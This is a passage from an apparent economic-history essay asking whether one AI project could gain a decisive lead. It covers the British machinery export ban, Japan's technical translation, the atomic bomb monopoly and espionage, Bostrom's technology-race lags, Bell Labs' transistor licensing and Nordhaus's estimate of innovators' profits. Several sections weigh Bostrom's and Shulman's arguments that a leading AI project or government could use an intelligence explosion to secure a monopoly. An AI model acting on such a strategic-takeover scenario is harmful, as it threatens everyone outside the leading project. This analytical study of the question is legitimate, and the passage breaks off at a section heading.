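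The ban did make copying more expensive. A linen mill in Ghent cost about £8 per spindle, against £4 10s to £5 in Belfast. Part of that gap had other causes, because the Ghent building had room for 50% more spindles, and iron and coal cost more there. Still, foreign manufacturers are unlikely to have paid smugglers' premiums if they could have made equally good machines at home.

British machine makers bore part of the ban's cost. They could patent an invention abroad but could not legally ship the machine, so they had to open a foreign factory or sell the patent for a small percentage of the profit. The ban protected cotton manufacturers by reducing the machine makers' share of the value, and it encouraged foreigners to build their own machines. By 1843 Belgium was exporting machinery to British colonies.

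Hansard also reports that year's debate in the House of Lords, where Lord Dalhousie argued that the ban was impossible to enforce, whatever its merits. Exporters sent machines out in pieces, none of which was illegal to export by itself, and one witness had boasted that he could export Edinburgh Castle. Lord Stanhope answered that the government could enforce the law if it required machine makers to report their customers. He also warned that foreigners would use British machines to undersell British goods. The bill passed, and the ban ended that summer.

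### What the lead was worth

Crafts (2014) reports in *Industrialization* that Britain's share of world industrial production rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880, while China's fell from 32.8 to 12.5 percent. Most of Britain's gain came while other countries were already using British techniques.

Britain's share of the whole world economy rose less. Some accounts put the increase at about eightfold, but this depends on the starting date. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that the United Kingdom produced about 1.1 percent of world output in 1500, 2.9 percent in 1700, 5.2 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870. The share therefore rose eightfold from 1500, for which estimates are very rough, but only about threefold from 1700, his last date before the Industrial Revolution. On these figures, Britain produced only about a twentieth of world output in 1820, despite its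 lead in invention, and never reached a tenth.

### Why some countries took generations

A country could know about a machine and have little reason to use it. Crafts reports estimates by the economic historian Robert Allen that a buyer of a spinning jenny in the 1770s would have earned 38 percent a year in England and 2.5 percent in France, and lost 5.2 percent in India. The jenny saved labour, and labour was expensive in England. This explains why France had the jenny within about seven years but made little use of it. Crafts is not fully convinced, because the jenny would have been profitable in France too if French buyers could have bought it at the English price.

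Many countries also lacked people who could understand the techniques. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. Americans could read British manuals, and Belgian engineers could read French ones. Japanese engineers at first lacked the books, and their language lacked words needed to translate them, such as terms for the steam engine and the telegraph.

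Japan's first cotton-spinning mill, at Kagoshima, shows how much this mattered. The adviser who planned it could not read an English book on spinning, so the local lord had it translated into Dutch, which took a year. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after the adviser's appointment and 96 years after the mill at Cromford. Britain's ban had ended 24 years earlier, and the Kagoshima mill bought its machines from an English company.

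The Japanese government then took over translation. It sponsored dictionaries that gave translators a common technical vocabulary, and it employed 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations, since a rival could paraphrase them. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 percent by 1896.

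To test whether the books helped cause this growth, Juhász and colleagues measured how useful British inventions were to each industry. They compared the words in the industry's English-language manuals with the words in summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. If **m** and **p** are the lists of word frequencies, weighted so that rarer words count for more, the similarity is

**m** · **p** / (|**m**| |**p**|),

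which is 0 when the texts have no words in common and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, and lead scored 0.007.

Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher increased their exports about 12 percentage points faster per year between the early 1880s and just before 1910. The link appeared only after about 1890, once the books were available. In regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages, the paper's estimates imply a difference of less than one point, perhaps because they had already absorbed the older British techniques. Elsewhere, the industries with the most to learn from Britain grew more slowly than others.

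Japan's earlier reforms probably do not explain the result, because the government had completed most of them by 1875. It is harder to separate the effect of the books from the effects of schooling and foreign expertise. Boys' school enrolment rose from 40 percent in 1874 to 91 percent in 1890, and the government hired 2,400 foreign instructors and advisers. Juhász and colleagues regard written knowledge as necessary for industrialisation but not sufficient.

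### Did secrecy fail, or did it buy time?

The ban can be seen as a failure, because the countries most able to compete with Britain had its main cotton machines within twenty years. Kokotajlo sees the British case this way, though he thinks AI projects leak much less than whole economies. But it can also be argued that secrecy held back all but a few rivals for decades. According to Juhász and colleagues, Britain and the United States still had 61 percent of the world's factory cotton spindles in 1911, while all the countries outside the industrial core had only 22 percent.

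The second reading is right that the lead was long, but the ban probably explains little of it. Anyone could legally buy British spinning machines after 1843, yet Japan's manufactured exports did not take off for another forty years. Britain's own position also held up well without the ban. Crafts estimates that Lancashire, the centre of the British industry, had about 46 percent of the world's cotton spindles in both 1850 and 1903. The later figure may be too high, given the size of the American industry by then, but Lancashire's share did not collapse after the repeal. Its mills could pay six times Japanese wages and still compete because they had skilled workers, specialised suppliers and experienced merchants close together, an advantage that foreign rivals could not smuggle out.

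The ban may have mattered more in its early years, when only a few people knew how to run the new machines. Brown's failure before Slater arrived suggests that keeping a few dozen experts at home could have delayed American cotton spinning, perhaps by several years. By the 1820s there were far too many experts to keep at home, and machine tools had made individual skill less important.

Manufacturers' secrecy may also have done more than the law to slow the spread of technology, since a mill owner who kept visitors out had far fewer people to watch than a customs service did. Jeremy considers this secrecy the greatest barrier to the spread of cotton technology, and he found that it persisted in Britain long after American firms had become more open.

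## The atomic bomb and the four-year American monopoly

The United States had a much better chance of keeping the atomic bomb to itself than Britain had with its industrial techniques. Britain had tried to control whole industries of artisans, while the Americans had one wartime project on a few guarded sites. People who expect a single AI project to leap ahead often cite the bomb project because it gave one country a weapon no other country had, but that monopoly lasted only four years.

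### A large project, but a small part of the economy

*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the cost of the American programme at $1.83 billion between the discovery of fission and August 1945. That was about 0.75 percent of one year's US economic output, or nine days of American war spending. Spending on the programme peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 percent of output. The Manhattan Project, which covered the programme's last three years, employed about 125,000 people in June 1944, or one in five hundred American workers.

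Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built or ran factories. About 60 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, mainly for plants that separated the rare form of uranium used in a bomb from the common form. All the scientific work cost about 8 percent, or roughly $150 million. But even with more money, the project could not have hired many more top physicists in the time available, and the United States had gained some of its best because Hitler drove them out of Europe.

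### How much was already public

The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered in December 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and published almost at once. When the news spread in January, three physicists in different places realised within about a week that fission might cause a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, who had thought of chain reactions in 1933 and kept the idea secret, persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish, but could not persuade Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which published articles in March and April 1939. By the end of April Germany had a secret project, and Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan later started their own.

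Scientists published several other key results, but often the people who needed them didn't notice. Soviet physicists reported in 1940 that graphite was suitable for use in reactors, but German physicists, who had wrongly ruled it out, never discovered their mistake. An American paper of 1940 described an element that was a step towards plutonium, and Soviet physicists noticed it only three years later, after spies had told them why plutonium mattered.

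Ord's diagram of what a country needed to build a bomb shows two main routes, with eight requirements for the uranium route and eleven for the plutonium route. Both needed fission, the chain reaction and a government willing to pay. The other requirements were materials, industrial processes and the bomb itself. Countries got stuck at different points. The Americans overlooked the right approach to a uranium bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. The head of the American committee had also filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied.

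Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the project that won the race to build the atomic bomb as a joint effort by the United States, Britain and Canada, with many specialists who had emigrated from Europe. By the end of the war, however, the United States controlled the weapons.

### How long the other powers took

| Country | First atomic bomb | Years after the US | First hydrogen bomb | Years after the US |
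|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4.1 | August 1953 or November 1955 | 0.8 or 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | 7.2 | 1957 | about 5 |
| France | February 1960 | 14.6 | 1968 | about 16 |
| China | October 1964 | 19.3 | 1967 | about 15 |

Shulman (2011) points out that the Soviet test benefited from espionage and the British test from formal participation in the Manhattan Project. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, while Britain did not decide to build its own bomb until 1947, after the United States had ended most nuclear cooperation in 1946. A country's lag seems to have depended at least as much on when it committed money and labour as on how much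 it knew.

The Soviet Union was either nine months or three years behind the United States on the hydrogen bomb, depending on what counts as one. The historian David Holloway describes the tests in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The American test of November 1952 yielded about ten megatons, equal to ten million tons of TNT. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion but yielded only 0.4 megatons, and its design could not be scaled up indefinitely. It tested its first bomb comparable in principle to the American one in November 1955.

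### How much time the spies saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are similar, and Ord gives the usual range as one to two years. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated 18 months or more in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report from November 1950, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission as saying that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had alone saved one to two years.

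The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. The two early ones come from American officials who could not see Soviet records. The historian Richard Rhodes based his estimate of two years mainly on plutonium, which the Soviet Union learned about from spies in March 1943 and would otherwise have learned about in August 1945. But the Soviet project was tiny during those years, so learning about plutonium 29 months earlier may have saved much less time than that.

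The stolen documents also left Soviet scientists with a lot of work to do. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, could not tell most colleagues where his information came from. According to a summary of Holloway's research by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he proposed promising ideas in seminars, and the physicists then did their own research. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped to start the British project, reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He noted that the bomb's designers had to check everything in case Fuchs's description was unreliable, although the first Soviet bomb followed the American design.

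Uranium was a more serious problem. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had secretly secured 97 percent of the world's known supply. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany found a hundred tons of uranium oxide, which by Kurchatov's estimate saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Large deposits turned up in the Soviet zone of Germany in 1946. The American hold on uranium weakened because the metal was fairly common and few people had looked for it before the war.

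Spies contributed much less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb than to the atomic bomb. Fuchs reported on an early American design, but it proved misleading, and Peierls relates that Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. According to Kirkus Reviews, Holloway considers the Soviet hydrogen bomb largely home-grown. Yet on either definition the lag was shorter than for the atomic bomb, so espionage cannot be the main reason that Soviet lags were short. By the 1950s the Soviet Union had its own reactors, mines and experienced designers.

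### The value of knowing that it worked

Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that a bomb was feasible. Before 1945, governments risked spending a fortune and getting nothing, since nobody knew whether success would take years or decades. Afterwards, they knew that a large enough effort would succeed.

The Soviet Union made the bomb its top priority only after Hiroshima, although it had begun receiving Western secrets in 1941. The British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow that autumn, but with the German army approaching, the government did nothing about it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, also suspected a trick. Detailed American secrets followed, yet as late as May 1945 Beria and Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, asked for only about 400 more staff for the main laboratory. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people,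 a third of them in eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany.

The bombing of Hiroshima did more to expand the Soviet programme than four years of secret reports. But the end of the war in Europe had also freed people and factories, and Hiroshima showed how much political power the bomb might bring as well as proving that it worked. Because these effects are hard to separate, it is difficult to say how many years the Soviets saved by knowing that a bomb was feasible.

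The Americans gave away more three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, when they released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes it as a delicate exercise in openness. Groves wanted the report to settle which facts scientists could discuss and which they had to keep secret. The second edition omitted a revealing sentence about reactors. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realised that the missing sentence was important.

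### Bostrom's table of technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used the atomic bomb and five other races between the superpowers to estimate how far ahead the first AI project might be.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | United States | 4 |
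| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | United States | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | Soviet Union | 4 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States | Soviet Union | 60 |

He concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical of strategically important projects. If an AI takes only hours, days or weeks to go from human level to far beyond it, two projects are very unlikely to be going through this stage at once. If the process takes decades, several projects probably will be. For anything in between, either outcome is possible.

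One project may finish well before another even if the two overlap. In Bostrom's example, the process takes a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and fast for the last three. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the fast stage. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

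His argument needs only a rough estimate of the usual lag, but six cases is a small sample, and the figures depend on definitions. For example, the missile dates appear to be those of first deployment. If they were those of first successful flight, the order would reverse, because the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile successfully in August 1957, more than a year before the United States. All six races were also between two governments that could spend almost anything to catch up.

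The Soviet Union lagged in building an atomic bomb mostly because it needed time to find uranium and build an industry. Peierls says the Soviet crash programme took about four years, roughly as long as the American one, though Ord counts only three years of major American effort. AI companies are already building the computers they need, so a rival that learned of a better method might not need four years to use it. Bostrom accepts that globalisation and surveillance could shorten lags, but he doubts that they will disappear. A rival with a different approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely.

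He also gives an example that involved no factories. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. Academics found the same ideas independently, without espionage, and published them in 1976 and 1978, so secrecy preserved the British lead for only a few years.

### Could the United States have dominated the world?

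Bostrom thinks the United States may have had, or could have acquired, a decisive military advantage during its monopoly and for some time afterwards. It could have built bombs as fast as possible and attacked any country that tried to develop its own. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who advocated a first strike or the threat of one. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar opinion that the United States could probably have stopped the Soviet programme but didn't use its advantage.

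Using the bomb to stop the Soviet nuclear programme would have been difficult in practice. The United States had only 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and about thirty bombers equipped to carry them. Holloway cites a Russian weapons laboratory's study, which concluded that even the thousand or so bombs the Americans had in 1953 would not have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union. Stopping the nuclear programme would have taken fewer bombs than defeating the country, but the Americans would have had to find the right sites, and Gordin notes that they had no agents on the ground there.

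American leaders also had little wish to try. Their country was tired of war and was bringing its soldiers home. In 1946 they proposed putting nuclear technology under an international agency, with no veto for the great powers. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could expect to be outvoted. He also made a point of not being intimidated. According to Kirkus Reviews, Holloway concludes that this made the Americans more cautious about using their monopoly.

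American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet programme would probably need 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a first Soviet test, but the test took place in August 1949. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to make longer estimates. Groves knew how much uranium he controlled and how badly the war had damaged Soviet industry, but he did not expect Stalin to sacrifice so much of the civilian economy for the bomb.

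America's military advantage outlasted its monopoly. For most of the 1950s, the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States. According to the Russian study, the roughly 5,000 weapons the United States had in 1957, including hydrogen bombs, could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. But the United States had few bombs during its monopoly, and by the time it had this many, the Soviet Union could strike back.

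An AI project might not face the same delay, because it can copy a finished model onto as many suitable computers as it has. Shulman argues that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, a lead like those between the first nuclear powers would let a government secure its monopoly, with much less spending and far fewer deaths than if the United States had tried to secure its own. The argument depends on a large speed-up in military technology as well as in AI research.

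### One weapon and the rest of technology

Hanson's view that intelligence is many separate skills also counts against the idea that a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce an AI that out-innovates the world. In his 2014 response to Bostrom, he argued that such an AI would need thousands of good software modules, which would take far more innovation than a project of that size could supply. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging it alone.

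The history of the bomb fits Hanson's distinction fairly well. Ord's eight or eleven requirements each contained many smaller problems, but they all served one narrow purpose, and everyone could tell when the project had succeeded. Hanson's objection is weaker if one general method can produce most of the modules, or if an early AI can write the rest. Because atomic bombs could not design better bombs, the Manhattan Project doesn't help us judge whether either condition holds for AI.

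The Manhattan Project produced only a tiny part of the period's inventions, and most of the inventors behind the high American share of innovation had nothing to do with the bomb. The monopoly on nuclear weapons also did not give the United States a lead in every other technology. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, eight years after its first atomic test.

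## Bell Labs, the transistor and the patents it had to license

Bell Telephone Laboratories was the research arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of the American telephone system. Unlike the Manhattan Project, it worked in many fields for decades, so it is a better test of how much of the world's innovation one organisation can produce. Its staff invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and founded information theory. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* describes it as the clear leader in industrial research until Silicon Valley overtook it in the 1960s.

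### About one percent of American research

In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people, a third of them scientists and engineers. That third made up about 1 percent of the country's scientists and engineers, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, filed about 543 patents a year between 1940 and 1970, also about 1 percent of the US total. More than 70 percent of the Bell System's patents came from Bell Labs.

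AT&T's research budget was of similar relative size. The federal government paid for 48 percent of AT&T's research between 1949 and 1959, about $609 million, which implies a total of roughly $115 million a year. The United States as a whole spent 50 to 100 times as much on R&D in that period. Since the country was producing around seven tenths of the world's inventions, Bell's share of the world's inventions was probably below 1 percent.

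A patent count gives the transistor the same weight as a minor improvement. Other companies cited the average Bell patent 4.5 times, compared with 3.1 times for other patents in the same fields. Weighting patents by citations would therefore raise Bell's share of the US total to about 1.5 percent. Even that seems too low for a laboratory whose 1950 staff included four future Nobel laureates in physics. Bell's share of the most important inventions was clearly much higher than its share of patents, but there is no agreed list of those inventions to calculate it from.

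### How the transistor spread

A transistor switches or amplifies an electric current. It replaced the vacuum tube, which was larger and often burned out. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first one at Bell Labs in December 1947, and their colleague William Shockley soon designed a more practical version. Bell kept the invention secret until 1 July 1948. That August, Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working for a Westinghouse company in Paris, applied for a patent on a very similar device they had developed independently. Even perfect secrecy would probably have kept the basic idea inside Bell for less than a year.

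Making transistors in quantity was harder. AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, opened the first commercial production line in October 1951, according to IEEE-USA InSight. Bell had held a symposium for military users the month before. An engineer from Hughes Aircraft recalls in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium* that Bell withheld its manufacturing secrets there and saved them for companies that licensed the patents.

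Bell taught those companies at a second symposium in April 1952, which lasted nine days and included a tour of the factory. Each licensee paid a $25,000 advance on royalties (about $245,000 in 2021 dollars). The royalty was 5 percent of a transistor's selling price at first and 2 percent from 1953. Hearing-aid makers paid nothing, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell. EEJournal found eight different figures for the number of companies that attended, from 20 to 40, and settled on Bell's own count of 26 American and 14 foreign licensees. Their advances would have come to $1 million, less than 1 percent of AT&T's annual research spending.

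Rivals soon made improvements of their own. Texas Instruments, then a small company, hired Gordon Teal, who had worked out at Bell how to grow very pure crystals. Bell made a silicon transistor in January 1954, but Teal's group had one by April, and Texas Instruments was the first to sell them. Jack Kilby learned about transistors at a Bell course while working for another licensee, and later invented the integrated circuit at Texas Instruments. Shockley left Bell to start a company in California. Eight of his employees resigned in 1957 to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Two of them, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, later founded Intel.

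| Advance | Company | Year | Years after Bell's first transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent invention of the transistor | Westinghouse, Paris | 1948 | under 1 |
| Commercial production line | Western Electric (Bell) | 1951 | 4 |
| Silicon transistor on sale | Texas Instruments | 1954 | 6 |
| First Japanese transistor radio | Sony | 1955 | 8 |
| Integrated circuit | Texas Instruments | 1958 | 11 |
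| MOSFET, the transistor type used in modern chips | Bell Labs | 1959 | 12 |
| Microprocessor | Intel | 1971 | 24 |

The lags are short partly because companies adopting an innovation seldom have to repeat all the work behind it. McNicol (1974) makes this point in *Book Reviews*, writing about John Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology*, a study of how semiconductors spread between countries.

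The United States kept its lead in semiconductors much longer than Bell did. According to a Commerce Department report cited in *Contributions of the Electronic Semiconductor Technology to the U.S.*, a paper in the CIA's online archive, 18 of the industry's 19 pivotal innovations came from the United States. Even so, American companies' share of the world market fell in the mid-1980s, and Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) recall that many people then feared the end of American dominance in science-based industries.

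### What the 1952 licences added

Bell's licensing appears to have helped the transistor spread. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) compares citations to 72 of Bell's transistor patents with citations to other companies' patents from the same year and technical field that inventors had cited equally often before 1952. After Bell began licensing, other companies' citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group. The increase was almost as large in distant fields of technology as in the transistor's own.

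When the royalty fell to zero in 1956, citations did not rise further, so access to a licence seems to have mattered more than its price. Companies that had attended a symposium increased their citations by about 600 percent, though they may have been the most interested from the start. Companies that had not attended still accounted for two thirds of the total increase. They could read the patents and the symposium lectures, which Bell published in a book that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook". Moses Brown, by contrast, had owned copies of English spinning machines but could not make them work until Samuel Slater arrived.

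The size of the effect is uncertain because no other patents of the period closely resemble the transistor patents. Watzinger and colleagues had earlier used a broader set of transistor patents and estimated an increase of only 52 percent. Nagler and colleagues also compared citations to the same patents from different industries, which doesn't require finding similar patents. They still found a strong increase outside telecommunications, but could not tell whether the licences led to more inventions or to the same inventions sooner.

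### The 1956 settlement

In January 1949 the US government sued AT&T for monopolising the market in telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would be split into three competing companies. The Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied to keep the Bell System whole. The settlement of January 1956 left the system intact, but required Bell to license its existing patents for free and its future patents at reasonable royalties. It also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications. The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all US patents in force, and more than half were mainly useful in other industries.

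Watzinger and colleagues used the settlement to measure how much Bell's patents had been holding other inventors back. They took 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit and matched them with 70,180 patents belonging to others. Each comparison patent was in the same technical class as a Bell patent, came out in the same year and had as many citations before 1949. The researchers then counted citations by companies other than the patent's owner and calculated

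(*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>0</sub>) − (*C*<sub>1</sub> − *C*<sub>0</sub>),

where *B* is the average number of citations a year to a Bell patent and *C* is the average for the comparison patents. The subscript 0 stands for 1949 to 1954 and 1 for 1955 to 1960. Subtracting the second change from the first removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the tendency of inventors to cite old patents less.

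A Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies in the later period, 17 percent more than the estimated 0.115 it would have received without the settlement. Citations to Bell's patents and the comparison patents had followed the same trend until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive relatively more in 1955, when companies could already have known the likely terms, and the gap closed around 1960 as many of them expired. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), which summarises the final version of the study, dates the start of the gap to 1956.

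If the effect was the same for all 7,820 patents, the settlement led to about 940 additional citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the inventions behind those citations at up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars. They reach that upper limit by assuming that nobody would have made any of the inventions without free access to Bell's patents.

Young, small companies and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 percent. For all other companies, the estimated increase was 6 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. Before the settlement, Bell usually charged 1 to 6 percent of a product's sales. It charged less to companies that offered their own patents in exchange, but newcomers had few to offer.

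General Electric, Westinghouse, RCA and ITT already had patent agreements with Bell, and they did not start citing its patents more often. If the increase in citations had simply reflected a boom in Bell's fields, these companies' citations should have risen too. Citations by former Bell employees and their co-inventors fell, so they did not cause the increase either.

The study also gives a larger but less convincing estimate. It estimates that in narrow technical fields where Bell held a patent, other companies filed about 25 percent more patents in the late 1950s than they otherwise would have. But these fields were much busier from the start, with nearly ten applications a year against about two in fields where it held none. The calculation assumes that both kinds of field would otherwise have gained the same *number* of applications. If they would instead have grown by the same *percentage*,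 the paper's averages imply an excess of only about 6 percent.

The 17 percent estimate does not have this problem, because the two groups started at the same level. It implies that about 85 percent of the later citations to Bell's patents would have happened anyway. An inventor doesn't need a licence to cite a patent, so other companies could learn from Bell without having the right to sell what they made. Still, Bell's patents seem to have been a real obstacle for newcomers and a minor one for established companies.

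### Where Bell controlled the customers

Nearly all the additional citations came from outside the telephone industry, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio and video equipment, and motor vehicles. In telephone equipment, where the government had wanted more competition, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase.

A rival could now use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost nobody to sell to. AT&T's operating companies owned 85 percent of the country's local telephone facilities and 98 percent of its long-distance ones. They bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to make a patented product was useless without a market for it.

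Bell itself kept filing telephone patents at a healthy rate, so Watzinger and colleagues do not think the explanation is that telephone technology had little left to invent. The break-up of the Bell System in 1984, which gave other manufacturers access to Bell's customers, provided better evidence. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by 19 percent, driven by companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successor companies filed fewer patents but produced as many top inventions as before.

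Bell held back other inventors in its own industry mainly by controlling the customers. It could do this for decades with about 1 percent of the country's research, but it had no such control over the computer makers and radio manufacturers that used the transistor.

### Would Bell have shared without the lawsuit?

Bell had unusual reasons to license the transistor on generous terms. Its managers were reluctant to charge high prices for licences while the government was suing AT&T for monopoly. Moore later called the lawsuit "one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry". AT&T's permitted profit was also regulated and depended on its investment, so losing royalties gave it little reason to cut research. Bell Labs' staff grew from 6,000 in 1950 to 15,000 in 1965. An AI company may face no such lawsuit or limit on its profits, and it can sell its own products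 in the markets where its licensees would compete.

Bell had a motive for licensing besides legal pressure. Jack Morton, who led the effort to turn the transistor into a product, wanted to license it so that Bell could learn from other companies' improvements. PBS attributes a similar view to Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs. An AI company could have the same motive, but only while outsiders can find improvements that it would miss. If its own AI systems could do the research faster than everyone else combined, it would gain little from outsiders' help.

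The transistor would have spread to some extent even if Bell had been unwilling to share it. Mataré and Welker invented it independently, and Teal and Shockley took their knowledge with them when they left Bell, as researchers who move between AI companies do. Without the lawsuit, rivals might have had to wait longer and pay more, but Bell would have struggled to shut them out for long.

An AI company might keep more control over its inventions than Bell did by relying on secrecy instead of patents. Anyone could already read Bell's patents, which expired after 17 years, and the settlement removed the legal restriction on using them. A company that sells access to an AI model can keep its training methods unpublished, and no patent licence or expiry date would then make them available to others.

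## How much American firms keep of what they invent, and how fast rivals learn it

Bell Labs had unusual reasons to share its inventions, but American innovators in general kept only about 2.2 percent of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001, according to the best-known estimate. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) derives this figure from estimates of how much of an innovation's benefit a company keeps at first and how quickly competition erodes that share.

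### How 7 percent becomes 2.2 percent

If a new process cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $9, and the company that invented it can keep 7 percent of the saving, the company charges $9.07 and its customers get the other 93 cents. The company's share then shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the process and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes a continuous decline of 20 percent a year, which leaves the company 2.6 percent of the saving after five years and 0.9 percent after ten.

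Society goes on benefiting from the cheaper process after the inventor's profit has gone. Nordhaus combines his two estimates with economic growth of 3 percent a year and a discount rate of 10 percent, which makes later profits count for less than earlier ones. Let *α* be the share that the innovator keeps at first, *λ* the rate at which it erodes, *g* the growth rate and *r* the discount rate. If the benefit to society grows with the economy and never ends, the innovator's share of the total is

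*α*(*r* − *g*) / (*r* − *g* + *λ*).

With *α* at 0.07, this comes to 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27, or 1.8 percent. Nordhaus reports 2.2 percent without printing a formula. He probably used a higher *α*, since his eight main estimates range from 5.9 to 10.4 percent and their average, 8.3 percent, gives 2.2 percent. Either way, erosion removes about three quarters of an already small share.

Nordhaus estimated *α* from the profits and productivity of American businesses outside farming. If innovators kept much of the benefit, profit margins would rise noticeably when productivity grew faster, but they rose only slightly. He could not tell from the data how fast the profits eroded, so he chose a rate that fits how long companies keep renewing their patents. This choice affects the final share less than it affects *α*. If profits eroded at 10 percent a year, his average estimate of *α* would be 3.6 percent,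 and the formula above would give a final share of 1.5 percent. At 40 percent a year, *α* would be about 17 percent and the final share 2.6 percent.

A more serious problem with the data is that profits and productivity both rise in booms for reasons unrelated to innovation, so Nordhaus gave up on a version of the model that tracked profits from year to year. American productivity also benefits from foreign inventions whose profits go abroad. Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that American firms keep a few percent of the value of their inventions rather than half, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 1 percent from 4.

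### Profit above a normal return

Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are what a company earns from innovation beyond a normal return on its investment and risk. A company that spends $100 million on research and earns back that sum plus a normal return has no Schumpeterian profit. The 2.2 percent figure is therefore consistent with research paying for itself, but it does mean that innovators seldom earn the large surplus that would let a leader outspend its rivals from its own earnings. Nordhaus estimates that such surpluses made up 3.8 percent of corporate profits over the period.

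The figure is also an average over everything that raised productivity, including public knowledge that nobody tried to sell, such as better weather forecasts. Drug companies keep a substantial part of the value of a new medicine while its patent lasts. Farm productivity grew very fast, but neither farmers nor the makers of farm equipment became more profitable to match.

Nordhaus applied his estimate to the boom in technology shares between 1995 and 2000. In his example, if computer, software and telecommunications companies could keep 90 percent of the benefit of their rapid progress, their market value should have risen by $5.8 trillion, which is close to what happened. If they could keep 7 percent, it should have risen by $410 billion. A revised version of the paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), attributes the bubble to the alchemist fallacy. An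 alchemist who found a cheap way to make gold might expect to become rich, but gold would lose its value once others could make it too.

### Markups and dominant firms

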